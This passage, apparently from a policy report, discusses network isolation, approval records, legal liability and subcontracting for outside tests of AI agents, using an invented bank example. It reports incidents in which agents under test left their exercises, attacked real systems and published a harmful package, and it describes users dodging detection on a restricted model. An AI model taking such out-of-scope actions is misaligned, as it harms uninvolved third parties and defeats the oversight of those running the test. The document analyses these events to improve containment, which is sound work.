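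Stored copies are the safest choice and probably the most annoying one to run. If a model fails because the tester forgot to store a common tool, the score reflects the tester's library more than the model's ability. The tester can reduce this problem by logging requests for missing items, adding the reasonable ones and rerunning the test, but a company with a 48-hour deadline may not have time. Stored copies would still have been a sensible place to start for AISI's stated purpose.

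A list of permitted destinations is often less strict than it sounds, because some destinations let visitors post content. GitHub is a natural entry because it holds so many tools, but anyone with an account can also post there. The harmful code in AISI's most serious episode was a proposed change to a project on GitHub, which a list allowing the whole site would have permitted. In a reconstruction of the separate Hugging Face incident, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents began coordinating when one line of the configuration listed a shared message board, while none of 70 posted when it listed a mirror (a stored copy of another source) instead. Whoever writes the list therefore has to check whether visitors can post anything at each destination.

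For most hacking tests, the best default seems to be stored copies, plus a relay for the few things that must be live. Open access with a monitor should be the exception, because reliable monitors are hard to build.

### What testers and developers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all three changes, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI described this work as a first phase.

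The most important change may be that AISI now requires someone to justify internet access each time. Its hacking tests previously included access by default, a practice Anthropic confirmed in October had ended. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way, which should remove one of the reasons agents went out of scope in July.

Irregular plans to write down each challenge's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer. It is expanding human review of what models do during tests and has formed an internal team to question its beliefs about containment. It has also promised a white paper on good practice, including standards for internet access, which it said the field "urgently needs to discuss".

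OpenAI's response in August was a list of questions about its own approach to outside testing. It said it would review:

- how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and agrees on their scope
- how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards
- what it expects of testers on isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and stop conditions
- how testers and OpenAI should notify each other of incidents and escalate them

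These are the right questions, and that OpenAI asked them suggests its existing answers were incomplete. It gave a timetable of "the coming weeks" and said it would bring together national AI institutes, testers and other developers to work on shared practices. It did not commit to publishing its answers, so a tester or customer who depends on them should ask OpenAI directly who now decides on requests for internet access, and on what grounds.

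Governments have so far offered advice and imposed few requirements, so the terms of access are whatever the parties to a test agree in writing. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that voluntary US federal guidance in October urged developers to adopt policies on when to shut down a test, and to use AI systems for attack exercises only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. AISI also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements, though it hopes shared practice will later inform formal standards.

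### An approval record for the bank

In the invented example, the bank's test needs much less internet access than AISI's did. It doesn't measure how well an AI system can hack, so the agent has no reason to browse. The tester can download the test program's components beforehand, check the files and store them on the test machines. Email can go to a dummy mail server inside the test that stores every message instead of delivering it.

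One page is enough to record all this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether someone posing as a customer can make the agent reveal another customer's balance. The connection exists only so that the agent can call its model. |
| Destinations | The developer's model service, at its listed addresses, with any web search feature switched off. Nothing else. |
| Forbidden actions | Contacting any real person; creating accounts; uploading files elsewhere; using real customers' data or passwords. Anything the record does not allow is out of scope. |
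| Duration | Monday 09:00 to Wednesday 18:00. Approval lapses at once if the model version, the test program or the network rules change. |
| Live monitor | An automatic rule cuts the connection when a machine tries an unlisted address. A named analyst at the tester watches the runs and receives the alerts, as does the bank. |
| Person able to stop the test | The tester's shift leader or the bank's duty security officer, each acting alone. Both have tried the shutdown before the first run. |
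| Approver | The bank's head of security, by name, with the date and the reasons. |

Web search is an easily overlooked route to the internet. Some developers include it in the model service, so an agent on a machine that can reach only that service might still search the live internet through the developer's servers. The bank's firewall would record only ordinary calls to the model.

The entry on forbidden actions closes the gap in AISI's prompt. No list of prohibited systems can be complete, so the record treats every system as prohibited unless it is explicitly allowed. The tester should copy that rule into the prompt of any AI system it uses to generate attacks, because a rule that appears only in a contract won't influence the model.

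Approval needs an end date because the judgement behind it becomes outdated, as AISI's did. Earlier in 2026, AISI had reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. Progress has barely slowed since. In early December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. The bank's agent is less dangerous, but its developer may replace the underlying model halfway through a project, and an approval for the old version can't be relied on for the new one.

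The record requires a human analyst as well as an automatic rule because developers have relied heavily on AI to monitor AI. Johnson reported that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitoring when testing models because of the volume of data. The US guidance warns against relying on AI monitoring alone. A bank's test of one customer-service agent should produce few enough alerts for a person to read them all.

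ASD's advice is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of hacking ability. A customer-service agent is outside that scope, but two of ASD's recommendations also suit it well, namely giving the system short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. The bank could set the agent's login to the model service to expire at 18:00 on Wednesday, so that the approval ends even if everyone forgets.

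### Three vetoes and one signature

The tester, the developer and the bank should each be able to veto outbound access, or any later widening of it, because each knows something the others may not. The tester understands its attack tools, the developer has seen how the model behaves when a task gets difficult, and the bank knows what its agent can reach. If any of them thinks a connection is unsafe, the others should hear why before they open it. Refusing access usually just delays the test or makes it less realistic, whereas a bad approval can hurt someone who had no say in the decision.

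A developer's veto is the most awkward of these, especially in tests before release. A developer that is worried about the result could refuse the internet access an independent tester needs, then cite the low score as proof of safety. The veto should therefore cover only the internet connection, not the whole test. The developer should give its reasons in writing, and the tester should be free to publish that it asked for access and was refused, so that readers can take this into account when they judge the score.

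The bank is more likely to face indifference from the developer. A developer with thousands of customers won't review each one's test plan. It can set general conditions in its terms of use and cut off access to the model if something goes wrong. That is probably enough for a test that connects only to the developer's own service. If the bank wants to allow any other connections, it should ask the developer and not treat silence as consent.

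A developer's veto would probably not have prevented the AISI incident. AISI described open access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations, so a developer might well have approved the request. Giving three parties a veto can even increase the risk if each assumes that another has checked the request. The record therefore has one approver, who signs for the decision, while the other two parties briefly state what they checked.

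Unlike approval, a stop should need only one of the three, who can act without asking the others, but restarting should need all three to agree. The US guidance also calls for senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to make them only once they know the risks. For the bank, that could mean phoning the head of security in the middle of the night, which is another reason to record a name and number.

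All three organisations with a veto want the test to go ahead, and the outsiders it might reach have no veto. The bank can partly correct for this by choosing an approver whose bonus does not depend on the launch date, and by agreeing in advance that a disputed destination stays blocked.

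## Responsibility that a contract cannot transfer

The bank's head of security has signed the approval record, and the tester's engineers have agreed to set the network rules. If the test still reaches an uninvolved third party, both companies will check the contract to see who is responsible. Responsibility has at least four meanings, and a contract can transfer it in only some of those senses.

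| Kind of responsibility | In the bank's test | Can the contract move it to the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| Performing a task | Setting the network rules | Yes, though the bank must stay able to supervise the work |
| Answering to a supervisor | Explaining why the test reached an outsider | No |
| Owing compensation to an injured party | Paying the outsider for the damage | Not unless the outsider agrees |
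| Bearing the final cost | Being out of pocket after all the reimbursements | Yes, as far as the tester can pay |

The party that owes compensation may not be the one that ultimately bears its cost. Suppose a court orders the bank to pay an outsider €100,000, and the tester reimburses the bank. The tester has then borne the cost of compensation that the bank owed. If the tester goes bankrupt before reimbursing the bank, the bank still owes the outsider €100,000.

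### The rules in force in December 2026

Financial regulators in the EU, the UK and the US all hold that a firm is still responsible for work it hands to a supplier. Under Article 28 of DORA, the EU rule, firms that use contracted technology services to run their business "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for their obligations under DORA and financial services law (*Chapter V*, a copy of that part of the regulation from the law firm Hannes Snellman).

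In January 2026 somebody asked the EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, about a mobile network operator that also sold security monitoring and IT support. The operator already had duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, so it questioned whether a financial firm could insist on DORA's contract terms. The official answer, EIOPA's *3501*, treats the operator's NIS2 status as irrelevant. The firm's duties under DORA "cannot be delegated", and its contracts with such suppliers have to comply.

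In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Under the FCA's *SYSC 8 Outsourcing*, a firm that outsources a critical or important function "remains fully responsible for discharging all of its obligations". Its senior managers can't delegate their responsibility, and its obligations to clients must not change. The PRA's *SS2/21* applies the same principle to boards. Banks and insurers must also make a named senior manager responsible for their regulatory duties on outsourcing, so that the supervisor can question a person as well as the firm.

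The US version, the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) from three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC), does not have the force of law. But in the regulators' view, using a supplier "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibility to obey the laws that do bind it.

| Text | Version in force in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Articles 28 and 30 | The 2022 regulation, which has applied since January 2025 | Binding law |
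| FCA, SYSC 8 | Last updated 23 October 2025; next version due 18 March 2027 | Binding rules, with some guidance |
| PRA, SS2/21 | November 2024 text, effective since 31 December 2024; next version due 18 March 2027 | The regulator's expectations of how firms meet binding rules |
| US interagency guidance | June 2023 text; replacement proposed | Non-binding |

In the UK, the PRA's *SS2/21 Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021) lists the November 2024 version as current, although the PRA has already published the next version.

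The American text is the most likely to change soon. In September 2026 the three regulators and the credit union regulator proposed a shorter replacement. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that it would drop the long lists of things to consider in a contract and give more weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks would still be liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. According to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the regulators are taking comments until 16 December and will withdraw the 2023 guidance only when they finish the new one.

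Regulators have so far applied these general rules to AI as they stand. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that a May 2026 joint statement on frontier AI by the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury created no new requirements. The firm expects the FCA to judge firms' existing controls against a more demanding threat. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) took a similar position in July. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) calls DORA and the AI Act "a solid foundation" and urges firms to act quickly under both.

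### What the contract has to contain

A firm that stays responsible for a supplier's work needs some control over it, so the rules list terms that the contract should include. DORA's Article 30 sets a basic list for all technology services and a longer one for services that support critical or important functions. The UK lists also apply mainly to such functions.

| Term | DORA, Article 30 | UK texts | 2023 US guidance |
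|---|---|---|---|
| Written division of rights and duties | Required | Required | Advised |
| Right to inspect and audit the supplier | Required for critical or important functions | Required for critical or important functions | Advised, depending on risk |
| Incidents | Supplier must help, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Procedures for handling and escalation, where relevant | Notice of breaches, with their likely effects and the planned correction |
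| Co-operation with the supervisor | Required | Required | Terms on sharing data with regulators |
| Right to end the contract | Required | Required, with immediate effect where clients' interests demand it | Advised |
| Supplier's insurance | Not listed | Contract should state whether the supplier must have it | Advised |
| Indemnity | Not listed | Not listed | Advised as something to consider |

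The European lists do not include an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to reimburse another for certain losses. This suggests that supervisors care more about whether the bank can see, correct and stop what a supplier is doing than about which company ends up paying.

EIOPA points out that, under Article 30 of DORA, no other contract or internal policy may impede or limit the right to audit. The PRA says it is not enough for firms to negotiate audit rights, and expects them to use those rights when appropriate. A developer with a right to see Irregular's network checks would have gained nothing from it unless it asked to see one.

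These terms fill several gaps in the bank's first draft, but they are too general to settle who sets the network rules, so the bank has to specify that itself.

### The argument for the rule

The official texts mostly state the rule without defending it. A reasonable reconstruction of the argument has three premises:

1. The law places the duty on the firm.
2. A private contract binds only the companies that sign it, and neither the supervisor nor an injured stranger has signed.
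3. The firm chose the supplier and could have refused the service.

It follows that the firm still has to answer for the duty when the supplier does the work badly.

The premises about law and contracts are enough to show that the firm remains legally responsible. This is fair because the firm is free to choose its supplier. A small bank with no real choice can therefore object that the rule is unfair, but it cannot use that objection as a legal defence.

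The legal duty applies less clearly to a short test than to a permanent service. DORA's definition of technology services covers those supplied on an ongoing basis. The PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), the version due in March 2027, similarly tells firms to consider whether a supplier will do the work on a recurrent or ongoing basis before they call it outsourcing. A single three-day test may fall outside both definitions. The PRA also gives "off-the-shelf" machine learning models as a possible example of a purchase that isn't outsourcing. A model that runs on the developer's servers and answers the bank's customers every day looks much more like outsourcing.

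If an outside AI test isn't outsourcing, the detailed contract rules may not apply. A bank would gain little by relying on this gap, because it has bought help with its own job and still has its ordinary duty to manage risk. The PRA expects firms to assess the risks of every supplier arrangement, whatever its label.

A bank that is responsible for a tester's work is not necessarily at fault for every mistake the tester makes. The FCA's rules require a firm to use due skill, care and diligence when it hires, manages or drops a supplier for important work, and to keep enough expertise of its own to supervise that work. A supervisor who finds that the bank did all this might well treat a tester's error leniently, but the bank must still answer the supervisor's questions itself.

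The strongest premise is that a contract cannot limit the claims of people who are not party to it. Lowenstein Sandler recounts that 15 real systems downloaded and ran a harmful software package that a model had published. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Nothing suggests that the systems' owners were parties to the agreement between Anthropic and Irregular, so no clause in it could reduce what they might claim.

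Legislation, unlike a contract, can make a supplier answerable to the supervisor alongside the firm that hired it. The PRA has statutory powers to demand certain information directly from suppliers, and EU authorities directly oversee the critical third-party providers on which many financial firms depend. These powers do not reduce the hiring firm's own responsibility.

### Banks with little choice

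The premise about choice is much weaker. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes how small American banks depend on core providers, the companies that run their main account systems. Market concentration can leave these banks with "little negotiating power and few realistic alternatives", and fees for leaving may make an exit plan useless. Regulators accept part of this complaint. In *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, Campbell (2026) reports their view that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks.

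A small bank buying access to a large developer's model may be in much the same position. It gets standard terms, and the developer probably won't agree to let it inspect the premises. The bank also lacks the skill to learn much from an inspection. Anthropic missed one of its own four incidents when it first searched its records, so a bank's auditor would have been unlikely to find it.

The bank doesn't have to buy. Refusing is more practical for a customer-service agent than for an account system, because the bank's staff can keep answering customers for another year, but the bank can't stop keeping accounts. Refusing still has drawbacks, particularly if competitors accept the same terms and cut their costs.

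Buying an agent that can do less is often a better solution. The bank could, without special help from the developer, launch one that explains products and opening hours but can't look up accounts or send email. A failure could then do much less damage, so the bank would need to know much less about the model.

Banks can also act together. The US guidance mentions negotiating as a group, and the PRA allows independent certificates and pooled audits, in which several firms inspect a supplier jointly. Lucy (2026) reports in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* that the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, is in early talks about a body that would certify technology suppliers after voluntary checks. A certificate would make checking a supplier cheaper, but each bank would still have to decide whether it covered the risk in question.

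The PRA expects a firm to report when a supplier of important services refuses the terms the firm needs. One small bank's report may not change a developer's mind, but if twenty banks reported the same developer, the supervisor could see a pattern of refusals that no single bank could have found.

These steps don't fully answer the objection, because a bank could take all of them and still be responsible for a fault it had no way of discovering. But letting a bank shed responsibility by choosing a supplier too powerful to inspect seems worse. The bank would have a reason to prefer such suppliers, and its customers would have nobody to hold to account. Under the US guidance, which takes a sensible middle position, a bank with limited negotiating power should work out what risk the missing terms leave, decide whether it can accept that risk, and look elsewhere if it can't.

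### What indemnities, caps and insurance do

Suppose that after a late change to the test machines, the agent's email goes to real addresses instead of the dummy mail server. The tester's attacks make the agent send hundreds of alarming messages in the bank's name to an online shop. The shop suspects a break-in, closes its order system for two days and loses €300,000.

The bank spends €200,000 on lawyers and investigators, and its supervisor fines it €100,000 for overseeing the test poorly. If a court also orders the bank to compensate the shop in full, it pays €600,000 in total.

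The tester has promised to indemnify the bank for the shop's claim and the bank's own costs, which total €500,000. The promise does not cover the fine, because many legal systems restrict passing a regulator's fine to another party. A liability cap, the most one party must pay the other under the contract, may reduce the payment further.

| Arrangement with the tester | Tester or its insurer pays the bank | Bank's final cost |
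|---|---|---|
| No indemnity, and no successful claim for breach of contract | €0 | €600,000 |
| Indemnity capped at €250,000; the tester can pay | €250,000 | €350,000 |
| The same indemnity; the tester has €80,000 and no insurance | €80,000 | €520,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity; insurance of €1 million covers the event | €500,000 | €100,000 |

The indemnity makes a difference of up to €500,000 to the bank but no difference to the shop or the supervisor. In every row, the shop has a judgment against the bank for €300,000, and the supervisor has fined the bank.

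The €250,000 cap doesn't bind the shop either, because the shop never agreed to it. If the court had held the tester liable instead, the shop could have claimed the full €300,000 from the tester. But if the tester had only €80,000 and no insurance, the shop would have been left €220,000 short, no matter how generous an indemnity the tester had given the bank.

Testers have decent reasons to want caps on their liability. A small company that earns €50,000 from a test can't sensibly risk ten times that amount on each job. An uncapped promise from such a company may also be worth little more than a capped one, since the bank can't collect money the tester doesn't have. The bank should look at the tester's finances and insurance before arguing at length over the cap.

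Insurance helps only if the policy covers the event. An insurer might argue that its policy excludes a test like this because the test is a deliberate attack, so it is better to get written confirmation of coverage beforehand. The US guidance suggests that contracts specify the type and amount of insurance, require proof of it, and oblige the supplier to report material changes. Where appropriate, the policy can name the bank as an additional insured party.

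The policy's limit may also have to cover every claim made in a year. If one fault at the tester affects four customers and each claims €500,000, the claims come to €2 million. A €1 million policy, shared equally, would pay each customer about €250,000. A fault can affect several customers at once, as when one set of security issues at Irregular affected the tests of four developers.

Under the US guidance, banks should check whether an indemnity clause also requires them to hold the supplier harmless, which means protecting it from claims. A bank that accepts such a clause in a developer's standard terms could have to pay for the developer's losses as well as its own. Baker McKenzie advises financial firms to review their terms with AI suppliers and consider whether they have suitable insurance.

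### Whether suppliers become less careful

If the bank has to answer for the tester's mistakes, the tester may have less reason to avoid them. This objection has some merit, especially if the contract sets a low cap on the tester's liability.

Suppose the tester could automate its network check for €25,000, cutting the chance of the €600,000 incident from 10% to 2%. The check would save €48,000 on average, so someone should pay for it. But with the cap at €250,000, the tester itself would save an average of only 8% of €250,000, or €20,000. That is less than the check costs, so the tester would skip it if it considered only money.

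The bank bears the other €350,000 of the loss, so the check would save it €28,000 on average. The bank would therefore benefit from paying for the check itself. This partly answers the objection, because keeping the firm responsible gives it a reason to buy precautions that the supplier would leave out. But the bank must know that the check is missing, which is one reason audit rights matter even to a firm with a good indemnity.

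Raising the indemnity cap makes the tester more careful but can make the bank less so. If the indemnity is uncapped and the tester is solvent, the bank stands to lose only its €100,000 fine, and its average saving from the check falls to €8,000. Its duty to the supervisor then becomes a large part of its reason to be careful. The best arrangement probably leaves both companies exposed to a substantial loss.

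The legal rule doesn't excuse the supplier. The bank can still sue it for breach of contract or switch to another supplier, and injured strangers may have direct claims against it. The objection is most serious for a tester with little money and few other customers, because it has the least to lose.

### Where AI developers stand

A developer that hires a tester is in a position like the bank's, but under different laws. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The ESAs list transparency, technical documentation and cybersecurity among these duties, and the Act also requires the companies to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. Because these duties fall on the model's provider, a developer can't transfer them to its tester by contract. But the Act has no counterpart to DORA's Article 30 specifying what a developer's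 contract with a tester must contain.

California's Senate Bill 53 is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outside assessors, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It mainly covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable, material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act similarly focuses on the largest risks. The break-ins during Irregular's tests, as the companies have described them, were far below such thresholds.

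A developer's legal duty to oversee its tester is therefore much less detailed than a bank's, at least for smaller harms. Anthropic's commitment to make the fixes as if it alone were responsible went beyond what these laws clearly demand. This is welcome, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment more easily than a bank can avoid its duties under DORA.

A large developer can hardly cite weak bargaining power, as a small bank might, because it can usually get the audit rights it asks for from a much smaller tester.

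The bank shouldn't treat the developer's compliance with AI law as a substitute for its own compliance with DORA. EIOPA's answer concerned a telecoms company under NIS2, but the same reasoning should apply to an AI developer. The bank still needs its contract terms even if the developer says it already has a regulator.

### What remains untested in court

The bank's €600,000 bill depends on a court ordering it to compensate the shop, which is the least certain part of the example. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who must pay when an AI system intrudes on a stranger's computer during a test.

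The bank's responsibility to its supervisor doesn't settle whether it must compensate the shop. Article 28 concerns the bank's obligations under DORA and financial services law, and it doesn't expressly give the shop a right to compensation. In English and American law, a company is not usually liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor it hires, though there are exceptions, including for some unusually dangerous work. A court might therefore find the bank fully answerable to its supervisor but leave the tester to pay the shop. It is an open question whether a hacking test on a model without its usual safeguards counts as unusually dangerous work, and the answer matters more to developers than to this bank.

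A claimant would normally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Before the summer of 2026, a tester might have argued that nobody could foresee a model leaving an exercise and attacking a real company. That argument is much harder to make now that several developers have published accounts of this happening. The claimant would still have to connect its loss to one company's carelessness, and in the January incident both the open connection and Anthropic's broken stop command contributed.

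Computer-crime law is hard to apply to these cases. It generally requires a person to have intended unauthorised access, but the engineers in Irregular's tests meant to attack a mock-up. A model can't be a defendant. Anthropic's finding that Claude had recognised signs of a real system may help show that the developer trained it poorly, but it is weak evidence of what any engineer intended. AISI's case differs because its staff opened the internet connection on purpose, though they did not intend the attacks that followed.

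The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make the law clearer for individuals harmed by software. It doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and it is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Because it protects individuals, a shop that is a company couldn't use it. It would also be hard to apply to a model that a developer is still testing and hasn't put on the market.

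Proof may be as big an obstacle as the law. Lowenstein Sandler says the companies behind the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents held the main record of what had happened and reviewed it only after an outside event prompted them to. Some victims learned of the intrusion only when the developer told them. A company that sues may therefore depend on the defendant's logs to prove its case.

The bank and the tester can protect the shop from some of this uncertainty. Their contract can require both of them, and the cloud company, to preserve every log once an outsider complains. It can also have the bank pay undisputed losses promptly and recover the tester's share later. The bank and the tester should get their insurers' approval for that arrangement first, because many policies let the insurer refuse a claim if the policyholder has paid someone without asking.

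## Subcontractors, contractor access and dependence on one supplier

The cloud company in the invented example hasn't signed the contract between the bank and the tester, so a clause in that contract about preserving logs doesn't bind it. The tester has to put the same clause in its own contract with the cloud company. Lawyers call this flowing down a term. If the tester forgets, or the cloud company sells only on standard terms, the bank has only the tester's promise, because the cloud company that holds the logs hasn't agreed to the clause.

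The bank's control weakens further with each extra company. The bank can question the tester directly, but it has to ask the tester to question the cloud company. If the cloud company rents its machines from a third company, it has to pass the question on to that company, which the bank may not know exists.

### What DORA requires along the chain

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) contains DORA's detailed rules on subcontracting. They apply to technology services that support a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law.

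Before signing, the firm has to decide whether the supplier may subcontract such a service. It may agree only if the supplier can identify its subcontractors and has the staff and skill to monitor them. The firm also needs enough skill to monitor the risks itself, and it has to assess how a subcontractor's failure would affect the firm.

| Subject | What the rules require | What they leave open |
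|---|---|---|
| Approval | The contract lists the services the supplier may subcontract, and on what conditions | How the firm should judge a subcontractor it has never dealt with |
| Notice of changes | The supplier announces material changes early enough for the firm to assess them, then waits out a "reasonable notice period" | The number of days, and what counts as material |
| Audit | The subcontractor gives the firm and its supervisors the same inspection rights as the supplier does | Whether the firm can learn much from an inspection |
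| Exit | The firm can provide for termination if the supplier ignores an objection, makes a change too early or subcontracts something the contract doesn't permit | Who would do the work next |

A supplier may go ahead with a change if the firm hasn't objected by the end of the notice period. It can therefore bring in a new subcontractor while its email sits unread in the firm's shared inbox. The firm can negotiate a stricter contract that requires its written approval, or at least have notices sent to a named person with a deputy.

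A separate article of DORA requires firms to plan and test their exit from services that support critical or important functions. A bank can make little use of a right to terminate if it has nowhere to move the service.

DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. For services that support critical or important functions, the register must also list subcontractors whose failure would impair the service's security or continuity. This would normally include the company that hosts the developer's model, but not the company that cleans the host's offices.

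The contract must make the supplier monitor its subcontractors, but the firm stays responsible if the supplier does this badly. The rules do not require the firm to supervise every company in the chain itself. The Commission removed an article on monitoring the subcontracting chain from an earlier draft because it thought the article went beyond what DORA authorised. Bird & Bird's *Final RTS on Subcontracting under DORA has been published* records that the ESAs recommended no further amendments.

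If the bank's customer-service agent supports a critical or important function, these rules cover the developer's host. They may well not cover the tester's cloud company, because a three-day test isn't an ongoing service and customers would notice nothing if it stopped. The register was designed to record what the bank depends on, so it could leave out the tester's machines, even though they are the most likely to harm someone unconnected to the bank. The bank should keep a second list for tests, with the same details.

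UK and US expectations are similar to the EU's rules but looser. The PRA expects a firm to get notice of material subcontracting in time to object, to have equivalent audit rights over the subcontractor, and to be able to leave if the arrangement becomes too risky. The 2023 US guidance advises banks to keep a complete inventory of their suppliers. It also suggests contract terms on when a supplier must tell the bank about a subcontractor, which subcontractors it may not use, and when the bank can leave without penalty. A US bank may sign a contract without these terms if it judges the risk acceptable, but an EU bank is not allowed to for a critical function.

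### The reported access to Claude Mythos

AI models got out of a supplier's environment during Irregular's tests. In April 2026, the press reported that outsiders had gained access to a supplier's environment and used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The company offered access to a limited group of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) includes Anthropic's response and further claims from Bloomberg's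 source.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment | Anthropic |
| There was no sign that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic, while still investigating |
| The group had used the model regularly since 7 April | One unnamed person, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration |
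| A member of the group worked for one of Anthropic's contractors | Bloomberg's reporting |
| The group avoided hacking tasks | The unnamed person |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The unnamed person |

Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied. Its spokesperson referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access" but did not say that the access had happened. The live demonstration makes it likely that the access did happen. The evidence for the claim about other unreleased models is much weaker.

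The contractor's exact job is also unclear. SiliconANGLE describes a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, while Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* refers more broadly to suppliers that help with model development. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) doesn't name the company, and none of the three reports links the company to Irregular. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

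If the press accounts are right, Anthropic's limits on what a contractor's worker could reach failed. None of the accounts attributes this to a leak at one of the organisations Anthropic had chosen to give the model. A worker with access for one job could apparently use it to reach a model the job didn't require, and to let in people who had no job there at all. Anthropic could have prevented this by giving named people permission to use named models and checking that permission on its own servers at every request. A supplier's mistake could then expose only what that supplier's staff were already allowed to use.

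David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, blamed the number of people with access instead. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that thousands of people at about 40 partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". With that many people, even a small risk per person can make a leak likely. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. But the reported route ran through a contractor, so a shorter list of partner companies might not have prevented this leak.

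Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access through earlier security failures at several other companies and presents each as the cause of the next. That account is too simple, because although earlier failures may have helped the group, Anthropic still controlled who could use its model.

The time the group reportedly went undetected is as worrying as its entry. Bloomberg's source said that the group was still using the model two weeks after the announcement, and that it avoided hacking tasks so it wouldn't be detected. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would flag little of this activity. Simply comparing the people using the model with the people allowed to use it might have exposed the group on the first day.

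### One tester for several developers

Concentration risk is the danger that one supplier's failure harms the many organisations that depend on it. For example, the faults at Irregular affected tests for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Sharing a tester doesn't necessarily mean more accidents. Suppose every tester has a 10% chance of a serious isolation fault in a year, and a fault affects all its customers.

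- If four developers share one tester, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected and a 90% chance that none is.
- If each has its own tester, there is a 34% chance that at least one is affected, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four are.

On average, 0.4 developers are affected per year either way. Sharing makes bad years worse and good years more common.

A specialist may also be better at the work. If four less experienced testers each had a 15% chance of a fault, the average number of faults among them would rise to 0.6, so one good tester is probably safer for third parties on the internet than four mediocre ones. A shared tester can also run the same exercises on every developer's models, which makes the scores easier to compare. When it repairs a fault, all its customers benefit at once.

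A stronger argument against developers sharing a tester is that one interruption can disrupt testing for several of them at once. In August Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them. Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. If several developers lose their tester just before a release, each must either delay the release or test the model less, and all of them will be looking for a replacement in the same small market.

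### Whether a second tester helps

A second tester protects against the first one's failure only to the extent that the two are separate. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of a fault of its own, each hosting company also has a 5% chance of a fault, and a fault at a host disables every tester using it.

| Arrangement | Chance that no tester can work | Chance of at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
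| One tester | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Two testers with the same host | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| Two testers with different hosts | 1.0% | 18.5% |

If the two testers share a host, adding the second removes less than half of the risk of having no tester. If they use separate hosts, it removes about nine tenths. The last column is less encouraging because a second tester that runs its own attacks adds another network that somebody may leave open. A developer that mainly wants to protect strangers would do better to pay the second company to check the first one's isolation.

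Sharing a test program can also lead both testers to make the same mistakes. If the program contains an invented company whose name matches a real website, both testers' models may attack that website. An error in how the program scores attacks would give both testers the same wrong result, and the bank could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Before hiring a second tester, the bank should ask both testers which hosts, test programs and package registries they use, and which AI models they use to generate attacks.

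### Losing a model overnight

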